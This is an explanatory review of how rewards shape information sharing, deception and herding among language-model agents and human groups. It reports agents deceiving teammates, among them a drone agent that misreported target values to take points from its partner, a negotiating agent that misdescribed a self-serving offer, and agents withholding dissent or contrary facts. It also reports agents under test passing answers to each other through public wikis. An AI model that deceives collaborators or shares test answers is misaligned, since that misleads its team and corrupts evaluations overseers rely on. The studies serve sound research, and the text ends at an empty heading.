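The researchers tried three remedies: spelling out the best policy in the instructions, paying the sender a $1,000 bonus (10% of a task's value) for each piece of information it shared, and hiding the signs of how the other agents were doing. The bonus makes the message cost *k* in the reward formula negative, so even a selfish agent should send. The table shows how each remedy changed output.

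| Model | Policy spelled out | Bonus for sending | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2% | +1% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, but that was still only about half of the ceiling. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 5%, but its results varied so much across the five runs that the drop could easily be due to chance.

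For every model except o3, spelling out the policy raised output more than the bonus did, even though it changed no payoffs. A bonus described in a prompt also indicates that the designer wants information sent, and some of its effect may come from that hint. Only o3's results give much reason to think that the reward itself mattered, and they don't establish that o3 had been withholding information because it wasn't rewarded for sharing.

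Even for o3, the bonus did more than increase its willingness to send information. The share of requests it answered rose only from 60% to 69%, while the share of completable tasks it submitted rose from 45% to 77%. The bonus didn't pay for submitting tasks, which earned o3 $10,000 with or without it.

The researchers limited visibility to test whether the agents were competing without being told to. In the ordinary game, the prompt includes a board showing each agent's revenue, which could encourage a model to try to earn the most. Most of the models did better with the board hidden, but the researchers also removed public system messages and the agents' notes from earlier rounds, so the improvement might come from a shorter, less distracting prompt.

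All eight models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the systems developers use now. Still, a clear instruction to cooperate probably doesn't guarantee that current agents will share information, even when they lose nothing by sharing it.

### When one agent controls what another knows

Agents in Yadav and colleagues' game had nothing obvious to gain by withholding information. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, gave an agent a motive and an opportunity to mislead a teammate. Two simulated drones explore a grid whose cells are worth between −1 and 2 points. In each of four rounds, a coordinator picks a set of target cells and tells only the first drone which cells they are. That drone sees the whole map, while its teammate must rely on the first drone's reports. The teammate picks a cell, and the first drone then chooses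 from the rest.

Each drone should first maximize the team's total score and then, among options that tie on that, its own score. Over eight runs, the first drone misreported the value of 72 out of 128 targets (56%), including at least one in every run.

In one round, the two best targets were worth 2 points and 1 point. The first drone reported the 2 as a 0 and the 1 as a 2, so its teammate took the target worth 1 and left the better one for the first drone. The team scored 3 points, the same as if the first drone had told the truth and its teammate had taken the better target, but the lie moved one point from the teammate to the first drone.

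The first drone was therefore following its goals. The individual score is nominally an absolute reward, but only one drone can take each cell, so a good choice by one leaves less for the other. This makes the drones rivals whenever their choices don't affect the team's total. Ranking the team's score first did not prevent this, because the individual score still decided every tie in the team's score.

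Huang and colleagues interpret the false reports as a calculated trade-off between team and personal gain. The lies in the example fit that interpretation, but the experiment had no condition in which the drones were rewarded only as a team. Some of the false reports may have been mistakes. In another round, the first drone reported a hazard worth −1 as a safe cell worth 1, which could have lost the team points if its teammate had gone there. Running the same game without the individual score would show how many of the 72 false reports were due to the individual incentive.

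### Agents on the same side can deceive too

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues found that agents deceived each other most often when their goals were aligned, contrary to the common expectation that agents with the same goal will be honest with each other. They simulated a settlement that has to gather resources, gave groups of GPT-5.4 agents goals in the form of a story, let them talk freely and said nothing about deception or strategy. The agents' messages were deceptive 29% of the time when their goals were aligned, compared with 22% when the goals were competitive and 19% when they were mixed.

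Those percentages make competitive agents look more honest than they were. Agents with competing goals withdrew from conversation and hoarded resources, so they sent fewer messages that could contain lies. The percentages count lies as a share of messages, so they miss agents that withhold useful information by staying silent.

Shi and colleagues also compared what agents planned in private with what they then did. Aligned agents had planned their deception in about one in five deceptive rounds, compared with four in five for competitive agents. Planned deception mostly took the form of silence, with no deceptive message in 61% to 93% of those rounds, depending on the condition.

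Competition thus seems to have led the agents to withhold information strategically, as commonly expected, although it did not make them lie more. Scarcity is a more likely cause of the lies, since fabrication became two to seven times as common between the early and late rounds, as the settlement's supplies ran down. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a thesis that includes this experiment, reports that deception is more closely related to scarcity than to the alignment of goals. Some of the unplanned falsehoods may also have been careless mistakes, which would fit lack of skill better than bad intent.

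The thesis also gives a reason to doubt that models have a general habit of deceiving. In another experiment, groups of five agents played six different games for ten rounds each, announcing a move before making one. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in one game but did so 62% of the time in another. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15% to 97%. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, all the Claude agents broke their word in the first round, but only 6% did in the next, after seeing the results. The agents were making promises about their moves, not reporting facts about the world, but the results show how much a model's honesty can depend on the situation.

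### Does more information help rival agents?

Getting rivals to reveal everything does not always help. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, in three kinds of market. They told each agent to maximize its own gains and varied how much it knew about the others.

In one market, two agents swapped two kinds of goods. Some pairs knew only which good the other side preferred, while others knew exactly how much the other side valued each good. With the exact values, GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell from 98% of the maximum to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72% to 86%. GPT-6 Sol agents also bargained harder with the exact values. In markets that gave the second agent more room to exploit the first, they made an average of 1.5 counteroffers per negotiation that increased their own gains but reduced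 the total, up from 0.6 with less information.

The danger was clearer in auctions where three buyers and three sellers each named one price, without discussion. When the agents knew everyone's exact values and costs, sellers generally asked for more and buyers offered less, so some trades that would have benefited both sides did not happen. Total gains fell from 95% of the maximum to 64% for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7.

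Knowing exact values helped more when the two agents had ten kinds of goods to trade instead of two. With ten kinds, it raised total gains for nine of the ten models and made almost no difference for the tenth.

Even agents told to serve only themselves shared a good deal of information in their messages. Allowing 12 messages instead of two raised the total gains of GPT-5.1 agents by 31 percentage points when they started out knowing nothing about each other's values, but by only three points when they already knew the exact values. The agents were not always honest. In one negotiation, a GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised the agent's own share from 27% to 93%.

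In these markets, one side can use a fact about the other to take a larger share of a fixed gain, so a person might well want their agent to keep some things private. But when X, Y and Z are choosing a supplier, knowing a clause in a supplier's contract helps Y answer correctly, and Y can't use it to take anything from X unless the reward makes them rivals.

Erdogan and colleagues also tested a mediator that proposed the trades and whose goal was to maximize total gains. In markets where agents negotiating directly did better with less information, the mediator came close to the maximum total gains when it had exact values. This suggests that results depend on the goal of whoever uses the information as well as on how much information they have, although adding a mediator also changed who made the proposals.

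### Changing an agent's share of the reward

The most direct way to tell the three explanations apart is to change only what an agent earns for helping and check that it understands the payoffs. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) does this in a task where an agent chooses between earning a small reward now and uncovering, at its own expense, a danger that threatens someone else.

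In the full game, two agents each have a list of options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, and it has to pay a fee and give up a local reward to do so. It can then post a warning. To isolate the effect of the reward, Malenfant also ran a version with a scripted partner, so that helping always led to team success and refusing always prevented it.

In the scripted version, the local reward is worth 0.35 and team success is worth 1, divided between the two agents. If the agent's share of the team reward is α and the fee is *k*, then helping changes its reward by

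$$\alpha - 0.35 - k$$

With a fee of 0.10, an agent that cares only about its own reward should help if its share, α, is above 45% and refuse if it is below. The pair gains from helping in either case, because a success is worth 1 and costs only 0.45. Changing α therefore changes the agent's incentive without changing what is best for the pair.

Malenfant varied the share and used nine fees, collecting 3,015 decisions from each model. The table shows how often three of the models helped when helping would lower their reward by 0.05, leave it unchanged, or raise it by 0.05.

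| Model | Loses 0.05 by helping | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 by helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | nearly 100% |

These models responded to the incentive, because a habit of helping or refusing could not produce such a sharp switch at the point where the payoff changes sign. When helping made no difference to their reward, as for an agent with an absolute reward and no penalty for sending messages, their habits differed. GPT-5.6 Sol usually helped, and Nemotron-3 Ultra almost never did.

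Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 98% of the decisions where helping lowered its own reward, although it correctly identified the higher-reward option every time Malenfant tested it. Its written explanations sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent safe. A habit of putting safety first can explain these choices, but neither a lack of skill nor the reward can.

Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46% of decisions where helping lowered its reward, but in only 15% of those where the loss was 0.05. It must therefore have helped more often in some cases where helping lowered its reward by more. It also understood the payoffs perfectly, so it was not simply miscalculating.

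Some smaller models did fail for lack of skill. In the full game, Gemma-2-2B gave up reward to uncover the danger 78% of the time, but useful information reached the other agent only 9% of the time. An agent that wanted to protect its own reward would not have given any up to uncover the danger.

The experiment is limited as evidence about withholding. It measures whether an agent will pay to obtain a fact for someone else, which is more demanding than passing on a fact it already has. It also varies the agent's share of a team reward rather than comparing an absolute reward with a relative one. And because Malenfant describes the payoffs in a prompt, the results don't show what training on those payoffs would do. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* reports that models passed on more private information after training that rewarded useful messages.

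A model's behavior can also change with the set-up. Fable 5 seemed generous whatever the fee when its partner was scripted, but selfish in the full game, where a second copy of the model replaced the scripted partner. In the full game, it chose to uncover the danger 56% of the time when there was no fee, 6% of the time with a fee of 0.15, and never with a fee of 0.40.

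## Which rewards make group members copy each other?

A team can end up deciding without a fact because the agent that has it withholds it, or because that agent sees the others' answers and copies them. An absolute individual reward gives agents no reason to withhold facts if sending messages doesn't reduce their reward. But it can give them a good reason to copy, because other agents' answers are evidence about which answer is right.

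### How a cascade starts

In 1992, Banerjee published an economic model of people who copy each other's decisions, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published a similar one. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews these models and later research. In the simplest version, people choose between two options one after another. Each person has a private clue about which option is right and can see earlier choices, but not the clues behind them. Everyone earns the same reward for a right choice, however many others choose correctly, so this is an absolute individual reward.

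Suppose each agent in a long line must choose between suppliers A and B, which are equally likely to be the right choice. Each agent has one independent clue, which points to the right supplier 70% of the time. If the evidence is evenly balanced, an agent follows its own clue.

1. The first agent has nothing but its clue, so it follows it. Everyone else can tell from its choice what the clue was.
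2. If the second agent's clue agrees with the first agent's choice, it makes the same choice. If not, the two clues cancel out and it goes with its own. Either way, its choice reveals its clue.
3. If the first two agents both chose A, the third knows of two clues for A. Even if its own clue points to B, the evidence favors A by two clues to one, so it chooses A.
4. The fourth agent learns nothing from the third, which would have chosen A whatever its clue. It therefore faces the same evidence as the third and chooses A too, as does everyone after it.

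This is an informational cascade from the third agent on. If the first two agents disagree, their clues cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

The first two agents are both right with probability 0.7², or 0.49, and both wrong with probability 0.3², or 0.09. Otherwise the process starts again with the next two. The chance that the cascade, when it comes, is on the right answer is therefore

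$$\frac{0.49}{0.49 + 0.09} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 84.5\%$$

Adding more agents does not raise this figure, because in almost 99% of cases two matching answers start a cascade within the first ten answers. The clues of all later agents then go unused.

A cascade is easy to overturn because it rests on so little evidence. If two matching choices started it, the odds in favor of A are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, even if a thousand agents have since chosen A. An agent whose own clue is right 90% of the time and points to B should choose B, because that clue favors B by 9 to 1.

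Cascades form because agents can see earlier agents' answers but not the clues behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that if each agent could also see those clues, the evidence would keep growing and the agents would eventually settle on the right option. Agents that can talk could prevent a cascade by sharing their clues along with their answers, although an absolute reward gives them nothing extra for doing so.

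### Good for each agent, bad for the vote

The table shows how often a majority vote is right when agents answer in turn, as above, and when they answer separately.

| Number of agents | Answering in turn | Answering separately |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 83.7% |
| 25 | 84.5% | 98.3% |
| 101 | 84.5% | over 99.99% |

With three agents, this kind of copying doesn't reduce the team's accuracy, because the third agent ignores its clue only when the first two have already decided the vote. (The team loses accuracy if Y and Z both copy X without looking at their own clues.) In larger teams, the loss of accuracy grows quickly.

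But an agent that cares only about its own answer does better by copying. Suppose the first two agents have chosen A and the third has a clue for B. Given all three clues, there is a 70% chance that A is correct. Under an absolute reward of *a*, the third agent expects 0.7*a* from copying and 0.3*a* from following its own clue. Agents far down the line are correct 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% if they answered alone.

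Mann (2022), in *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition*, found the same trade-off in a model where some clues are stronger than others. When 25 agents earned a fixed reward for a right answer, more of them were right on average than if they had chosen independently, but the majority was wrong more often. The most common result was all 25 being right, with a smaller peak at all 25 being wrong.

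A team reward changes the third agent's choice. Suppose the team has five agents, and the last two will follow their own clues if the third does. If the third agent copies, A has three votes out of five and wins, so the team is right 70% of the time. If it votes for B, supplier B can still win with both of the remaining votes, and the team's chance of being right becomes

$$0.7 \times 0.91 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.784$$

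Here 0.91 is the chance that at least one of the last two agents votes for A when A is right, and 0.49 is the chance that both vote for B when B is right. So under a team reward, the third agent should vote for B, even though B is probably wrong.

With a mixed reward, the third agent gains 0.084*b* and loses 0.4*a* by following its own clue, so it should follow it only if *b* is more than about 4.8 times *a*. Giving the two rewards equal weight would still produce a cascade in this example.

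Even a pure team reward does not guarantee independent votes. If all the other agents copy the first one, a single dissenting vote can't change the result, so an agent loses nothing by copying too.

An absolute reward sometimes leaves an agent indifferent between choices, so its habits matter too. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' version of the model, an agent that finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin instead of following its clue. Its own chance of being right is 50% either way, but later agents learn less from its choice, and the chance that the eventual cascade is correct falls from 84.5% to 75.3%.

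### Changing the reward in the laboratory

*Information Cascades* (Hung and Plott, 2001) tested these predictions with people. One at a time, in random order, each person received a private clue about which of two states had been randomly selected, then announced a decision to everyone. The experiment compared three ways of paying participants.

When people earned money for their own right answers, cascades formed, as they had in an earlier experiment by Anderson and Holt. When everyone's pay depended on whether the majority was right, cascades were far less common. When people earned more for agreeing with the majority than for being right, substantial cascades formed again.

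This is the most direct evidence that an absolute individual reward causes herding among people. It also contradicts half of the common expectation, that shared rewards cause herding, because sharing the reward for a correct majority gave people a reason to think for themselves.

People copy less readily than the simple model predicts, even when they earn money only for their own answers. *Altruistic Observational Learning* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2016) summarizes Weizsäcker's 2010 analysis of 13 cascade experiments. People usually followed their own clue when that was the better choice, but they also often followed it when copying would have paid more, unless the gain from copying was large.

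People may be overconfident about their own clues, or they may be trying to help those who choose after them. To find out which, March and Ziegelmeyer had people guess in two parallel lines. Later players could see the guesses made in one line but not in the other. A right guess earned €1 in both lines, and everyone had the same evidence to interpret, so overconfidence should have affected both lines equally.

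When copying had only a modest advantage, people went against their own clue significantly less often if others could see their guess. The difference disappeared when copying had a large advantage. In a second experiment, the researchers also revealed the clues behind the visible guesses after each game, which made it easier to learn that these guesses were informative. Being visible then had a stronger effect.

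March and Ziegelmeyer explain the results by supposing that people value their own earnings plus a fraction of everyone else's. This is equivalent to making *c* negative in the reward formula, so that an agent gains when others answer correctly. People with an absolute reward may therefore still care somewhat about how the group does, but a designer can't assume that artificial agents will too.

### Copying an average

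Groups often estimate a quantity or a location instead of choosing between two options. Copying can harm these estimates too, because individual errors cancel out in an average only if they differ. In Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues' *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019), 141 people in 23 groups answered 16 questions about where things are in London, such as where most of the city's Korean residents live.

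Each person answered by moving a dot on a phone or tablet and could then change their answer. On some questions, people saw a star marking the average of everyone's first answers before they gave their second. Under individual rewards, people earned an entry in a prize draw when their own final answer fell in the right square of the map. Under group rewards, they earned an entry when the group's average was accurate.

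The researchers calculated the probability that seeing the star had an effect in a particular direction. A probability of 50% would mean no evidence either way, and they treated values above 90% or 95% as strong evidence.

| Effect of seeing the group's average on | Individual pay | Group pay |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of answers | 99.88% | 73.35% |
| Error of the group's average | 99.57% | 69.13% |

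With individual pay, people moved toward the star, and the group's average became less accurate. With group pay, there was little evidence of either change.

However, finding a clear effect under one pay scheme and an unclear effect under the other doesn't show that the schemes differ. When Bazazi and colleagues compared the schemes overall, the probability of a difference was only 76.25% for diversity and 65.35% for error. The experiment is good evidence that people with individual pay copy an average, but much weaker evidence that group pay prevents this copying.

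The individual reward also depended slightly on other people's results, because the prize draw had one winner and each entry someone else earned lowered a person's chance of winning. This probably made little difference, but paying a fixed amount for each accurate answer would have been a cleaner test.

In *Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups*, Deffner, Mezey and colleagues (2024) had 160 people walk around a virtual courtyard in groups of four, looking for buried coins. Participants could search for new patches of coins or join someone who had found one. Some rounds had five rich patches, and others had the same number of coins spread across 15 poorer ones.

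With individual pay, people collected about eight fewer coins per round when the patches were few and rich than in the other layout, but with group pay the two layouts produced similar results. When the patches were rich, joining others' patches benefited the person who did it, but groups collected less when more players shared a patch.

Deffner and colleagues used a statistical model to infer from people's movements when they had stopped searching and were heading for a successful player. In the rounds with rich patches, people headed for successful players more often under individual pay. The evidence from actual arrivals was weaker. People with individual pay were about six percentage points more likely to join a patch they had seen others using, but the uncertainty ranged from three points less likely to 16 points more likely.

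The players also competed for coins, because anyone who joined a patch took coins that its discoverer would otherwise have collected. But an agent that copies a right answer takes nothing from the agent that gave it. The result shows that group pay can reduce harmful copying, but only part of that finding applies to agents answering a question.

### When the best-informed member gives way

In the experiments above, people couldn't explain their answers to each other. Discussion should help, but people who are paid individually may still take disagreement as a sign that they are wrong.

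In another experiment, groups of four students had up to 15 minutes to discuss which of three companies was the best investment. One member had all 95 facts, which favored company A. The other three had partial information that favored company B, and nobody knew that one member was better informed. The researchers analyzed the 50 groups in which only the informed member preferred A at the start.

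Some groups then made one joint decision, while in others each member decided separately. In both types of group, some people received a fixed reward and others earned more for a more accurate decision. For people who decided separately, pay for accuracy was an absolute individual reward because it depended only on their own decision.

Pay for accuracy increased sharing in groups that decided jointly. They mentioned an average of 15.0 of the facts that only the informed member had, compared with 5.9 under fixed pay, but their decisions were not significantly better. In groups that decided separately, pay for accuracy made no significant difference to sharing, and decisions got worse. Members gave company A an average probability of 23%, compared with 37% under fixed pay.

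The informed members in these groups began by arguing for A, but many of them changed sides. In the second half of the discussion, arguments against A made up 29% of what they said about the choice, compared with 1% under fixed pay. Disagreement from three people is persuasive to someone who wants the right answer and doesn't realize that the three know less.

This study is close to the test that most research on withholding information lacks, because it combines scattered facts, free discussion and a cash reward that depends only on one's own answer. It gave no clear sign that such a reward makes people share less than fixed pay does, and the damage came instead from people giving up correct opinions.

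The experiment had few groups, though, with 14 in the condition that did worst and 11 in the comparison condition. Each payment for accuracy also had a 50% chance of being a random amount, which weakened the incentive. Because people with group pay also had to reach a joint decision, the experiment can't separate the effect of sharing a reward from that of having to agree.

### Paying for agreement

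Rewarding agents for agreeing with the majority makes the majority less reliable. A designer who can't check the answers right away might use such a reward, and it would work if the majority stayed reliable. But an agent that expects the others to choose A gets a larger reward by choosing A too, whatever its own evidence. In Mann's model, an extra reward for choosing an already popular answer sharply reduced the majority's accuracy.

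Abofol, Erev and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2023), in *Conformity and Group Performance*, measured this effect in groups of three people, who chose between two buttons 100 times. Each button either won 7 points or lost 5. For the first 60 rounds, one won 90% of the time and the other 70%. The first button then dropped to 50% without warning, making the other one better.

Each group of three chose a button by majority vote, and all three members received the points from that button, so the basic reward was a team reward. In half of the groups, each member also gained one point for voting with the majority or lost two for voting against it.

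At least one member dissented in 61.5% of decisions without these extra payments, compared with 37.7% with them. Before the switch, the two kinds of group did not differ significantly in how often they chose the better button. Afterwards, the groups paid for agreement adapted more slowly, and even in the last round they chose the better button only about half the time.

The payments explain why groups could get stuck. If all three members are choosing the worse button, one member who switches can't change the group's choice. Under the plain team reward, that member loses nothing by switching. With pay for agreement, the member loses a one-point bonus and pays a two-point fine, a difference of three points. Yet the others would learn from that dissenting vote that someone has noticed the change.

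### Paying for an unpopular right answer

If paying agents to agree causes herding, paying them for being right when others are wrong might prevent it. Agents can herd on sources of information as well as on answers. Suppose the better supplier is whichever wins on at least two of price, quality and delivery. X, Y and Z can each check only one of these points, and each votes for the supplier that wins on it. If the two suppliers are equally likely to win on each point, each agent is right 75% of the time.

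If all three check price, the team is also right 75% of the time. If each checks a different point, the team is always right. But under an absolute reward, X has no reason to check a different point, because X's own chance of being right is 75% either way.

Suppose instead that the agents with right answers split a prize of 1. If all three check price, each has an expected reward of 0.25. If X switches to quality, X's expected reward rises to about 0.42, because X sometimes wins the whole prize when price is misleading. Competing for a prize discourages agents from sharing what they know, but it can therefore also encourage them to look for different information.

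*Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2017) studied a version of this problem with up to 10,000 factors of varying importance, in which agents gradually imitated others who earned more. It compared a fixed reward, a divided prize like the payoff in a prediction market, and a new "minority reward", which pays for a right answer only when fewer than half of the agents are right. The table shows the results for 10,000 factors and includes an even spread of attention for comparison.

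| Reward for a right answer | What agents end up checking | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | Almost all check the most important factor | Lower than with a divided prize |
| Share of a fixed prize | The most important 10% of factors | About 65% |
| Fixed amount, only if most are wrong | All factors, in proportion to importance | Close to 100% |
| None, with attention spread evenly | All factors equally | About 80% |

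The divided prize reduced herding compared with the fixed reward, but agents still gave essentially no attention to 90% of the factors. A minor factor predicts the outcome barely better than a coin toss, so agents that check one are often wrong and seldom earn enough to make up for it. With fewer than ten factors, every reward produced over 90% accuracy, and the choice of reward mattered much less.

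The minority reward works because agents earn nothing when the majority is already right, so they can earn more only by knowing something that would have corrected one of the group's mistakes. In the supplier example, X would earn nothing by checking price, as Y and Z do, but would earn a reward a quarter of the time by checking quality.

Bazazi and colleagues object that people can't aim for an accurate minority opinion unless they know which opinions are in the minority. In most real groups, they would find out by observing or talking to others, which undermines the independence that the model assumes. The objection matters most for agents that get one question and a description of the reward. It matters less for agents that learn from rewards over many questions, as in Mann and Helbing's model, because they can learn which sources earn rewards without seeing the other votes.

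Mann's later model deals with agents that do see earlier answers. A right answer earns less the more agents have already given it. If clues are right 70% of the time, each earlier agent with the same answer multiplies the reward by 3/7. In the cascade example, the third agent would expect 0.7 × (3/7)², or about 0.13, from copying the first two, and 0.30 from following its own clue. So it follows its clue, and the majority vote is as accurate as if the agents had voted independently.

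The right multiplier depends on how reliable the clues are, which a designer may not know. Mann found that a wide range of values still improved on a fixed reward, except on very hard questions where agents did little better than chance. But if the penalty for popularity is too large, agents reject good answers just because others have given them. The reward also shrinks so fast that the tenth agent to give the same right answer would earn less than a thousandth of what the first earned, so it would have little reason to work on the question.

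Neither model lets agents pass on their evidence, so both miss a serious drawback of minority rewards. A minority reward could stop herding, but because it is a relative reward, it also discourages sharing. Suppose X and Z are each right 70% of the time, and X knows a fact that would raise Y's accuracy from 50% to 80%. With a minority reward, X earns something only when X is right and both others are wrong. Telling Y the fact cuts the chance of that from 10.5% to 4.2%.

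### When copying helps

Copying improves a team's decision when the copied agent knows much more than the others. If X is right 90% of the time and Y and Z are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 79.2% of the time if they vote independently, and 90% of the time if Y and Z copy X. But it is hard to know whom to copy, as the investment groups with one well-informed member found.

Copying can also help a group that needs a good solution but not the best one. Bazazi and colleagues cite problem-solving experiments in which people did better when they could see each other's work, because they could settle on something good enough instead of repeating the same search. Even in Deffner and colleagues' courtyard, groups with rich patches benefited from staying close together over short periods, when there was a new find to collect, though they did better over longer periods by spreading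 out.

Copying causes a loss only when someone combines the agents' answers and treats them as independent. If each agent advises a different customer, copying helps the customers, because later agents who copy are right 84.5% of the time instead of 70%.

Rewarding independent answers would not correct a team's wrong answer in a hidden profile, either. Mann's results assume that the agents' clues are not systematically misleading, but in a hidden profile they are. The team could correct its answer only by sharing the facts behind the votes.

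## Do language-model agents copy each other, and do their rewards explain it?

Language models copy each other readily, and in some experiments they do so more than people. Hung and Plott could determine whether rewards cause copying among people because they changed the reward and kept the task the same. Most researchers who study copying among language models offer no reward or never change it, so their results don't show whether rewards cause the copying.

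### Runaway recommendations

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people in separate online markets chose which unfamiliar songs to download. The new version used 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent received an invented age, country and taste in music. It saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of them to recommend. It received no reward for any choice.

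For each model, 1,440 agents did this without seeing what others had recommended. In another 16 groups of 720 agents, the agents went one after another, and each saw how many recommendations every song already had. In half of these groups, the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

The independent agents' choices show how much each song appeals to a model when there is nobody to copy. The researchers used KL divergence to measure how far the other groups' recommendations departed from that baseline. When the songs were in random order, the models departed on average about nine times as far as people had in Music Lab. When popular songs came first, they departed about four times as far. Models that reason before answering were less affected, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure.

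Songs have no right answers, so the experiment can't show how often cascades ended in error, but it does show whether they corrected themselves. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier choices had. Among the models, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first.

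The comparison with people is rough because the people listened to the songs, while the agents had to choose from titles alone. An agent that sees only titles has good reason to look at the counts, and the departures shrank when agents could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four. Still, the experiment shows that cascades can form among models without a promised reward.

### When a model gives up its own answer

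*Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) covers single decisions. The researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question, showed it another agent's answer and asked again. They chose the other agent's answer from the model's own ranking of the options. The model switched 48% of the time on average when that answer was its second choice, and 29% when it was the option the model had ranked least likely.

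Models switched most often when they were unsure of their own answer and assigned a high probability to the other agent's. The researchers call this second factor "perceived confidence", which is misleading because it does not measure how sure the other agent sounded. The other agent's credentials mattered less. Models switched 51% of the time for an agent with a graduate degree and 46% for one with a high school diploma.

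In a version with several other agents, models switched more when the prompt listed those who disagreed before those who agreed. An agent trying to be right should copy when its own evidence is weak, so an absolute individual reward would predict the effect of confidence. But the order of a list gives no evidence of which answer is correct, so a reward for accuracy doesn't explain the effect of order. Cho and colleagues did not offer or vary any reward.

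*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticizes this design because one model reading a prepared summary of opinions isn't interacting with anyone, and may recognize a famous psychology experiment. When agents instead learned each other's opinions in a round-table discussion, herding fell significantly and sometimes disappeared.

Models also copy less when they can solve the task themselves. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani found that the six models that could reliably solve the tasks conformed 10.4% of the time. People conformed 32% of the time in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, where everyone else in the group gave the same wrong answer. Each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for it.

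But models don't always copy in a way that would earn them more. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compares people and models in a search task where players guess locations on a grid for 15 rounds. The standard model agents copied a neighbor's earlier guess 77% of the time, compared with 54% for people. The agents' copying had little to do with payoff, although agents that copied to earn more should have favored successful neighbors.

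Models also copy each other outside the laboratory. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing discovered small public wikis and used them to pass test answers to one another. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyzed text written under 1,201 usernames. A page that took up a fifth of the list of recent edits attracted about a fifth of the newcomers' choices, and the number of agents that had already used the page made little difference. Agents also copied the wording on the page and parts of each other's usernames. The study did not vary rewards, but copying part of a username, such as "Scout", seems unlikely to have affected an agent's test score.

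### How conformity becomes withholding

An agent that copies the majority's answer may hide that it had evidence against that answer. Suppose Y and Z have announced that they favor supplier B, while X privately favors A. If X announces B too, Y and Z see a unanimous group and have no reason to ask what X knows.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, measured this in a hidden profile where five agents had to choose the better of two job candidates. In each of three rounds, each agent published a recommendation and could share one of its private facts. The researchers also asked each agent separately for its own answer, promising that nobody else would see it. Comparing the private answer with the published one shows when an agent said something different in public, though the private answer may not be what the model "really believes".

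The researchers also worked out when a small correct minority can win over the rest. Let *w* be the chance that an agent who disagrees with the majority publishes the majority's answer anyway, and *q* the chance that it then adopts that answer in private. Let *g* be how much more often visible disagreement moves agents toward the right answer than away from it. In each round, the number of agents who privately hold the right answer is multiplied by about

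$$1 - wq + (1-w)g$$

The minority grows if *w*, the share of the time that agents hide their disagreement, is below *g*/(*g* + *q*). If *q* is 0.5 and *g* is 0.6, this limit is about 55%. The minority then grows by 27% per round when agents hide their disagreement 30% of the time, and shrinks by 28% when they hide it 80% of the time.

On this task, discussion helped less the further a group was above its limit. The same was true on two of three other sets of problems, including Li and colleagues' hidden profiles. To test whether hiding disagreement was the cause, Mansuri and colleagues replaced what agents published in groups of four different models. When every agent appeared to agree with the majority, discussion brought almost no improvement. When they published the agents' private answers instead, only GPT-4o mini improved; the other three models were already publishing their private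 answers.

For those three models, hidden disagreement was not the main problem. Models that reason before answering often switched to the majority's answer in private as well. Some of this may be sensible, because the facts under discussion usually favored the majority when they switched.

When an agent changes its answer, it can also change which facts it shares. The reasoning models mostly shared facts that supported their current answer and withheld facts that pointed to the right one. So if X comes to favor B, it may stop mentioning its facts about A. Groups of GPT-4o mini agents more often shared enough facts but were worse at using them.

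Turning reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting, made discussion more useful in all six models the researchers tested this way, without any change in reward.

Mansuri and colleagues varied something close to a reward. In one condition, they told agents that a lone correct dissent was worth more to the team than agreement. In another, they told agents that they should avoid friction and were "evaluated on team cohesion as well as on correctness". Agents published the majority's answer more often in the second condition. The evaluation on cohesion resembles the bonus for agreement in Abofol and colleagues' experiment with people. But agents in the second condition were also told to defer to the group unless they were certain it was wrong, and that order may explain the effect instead.

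### Copying a teammate's cheat

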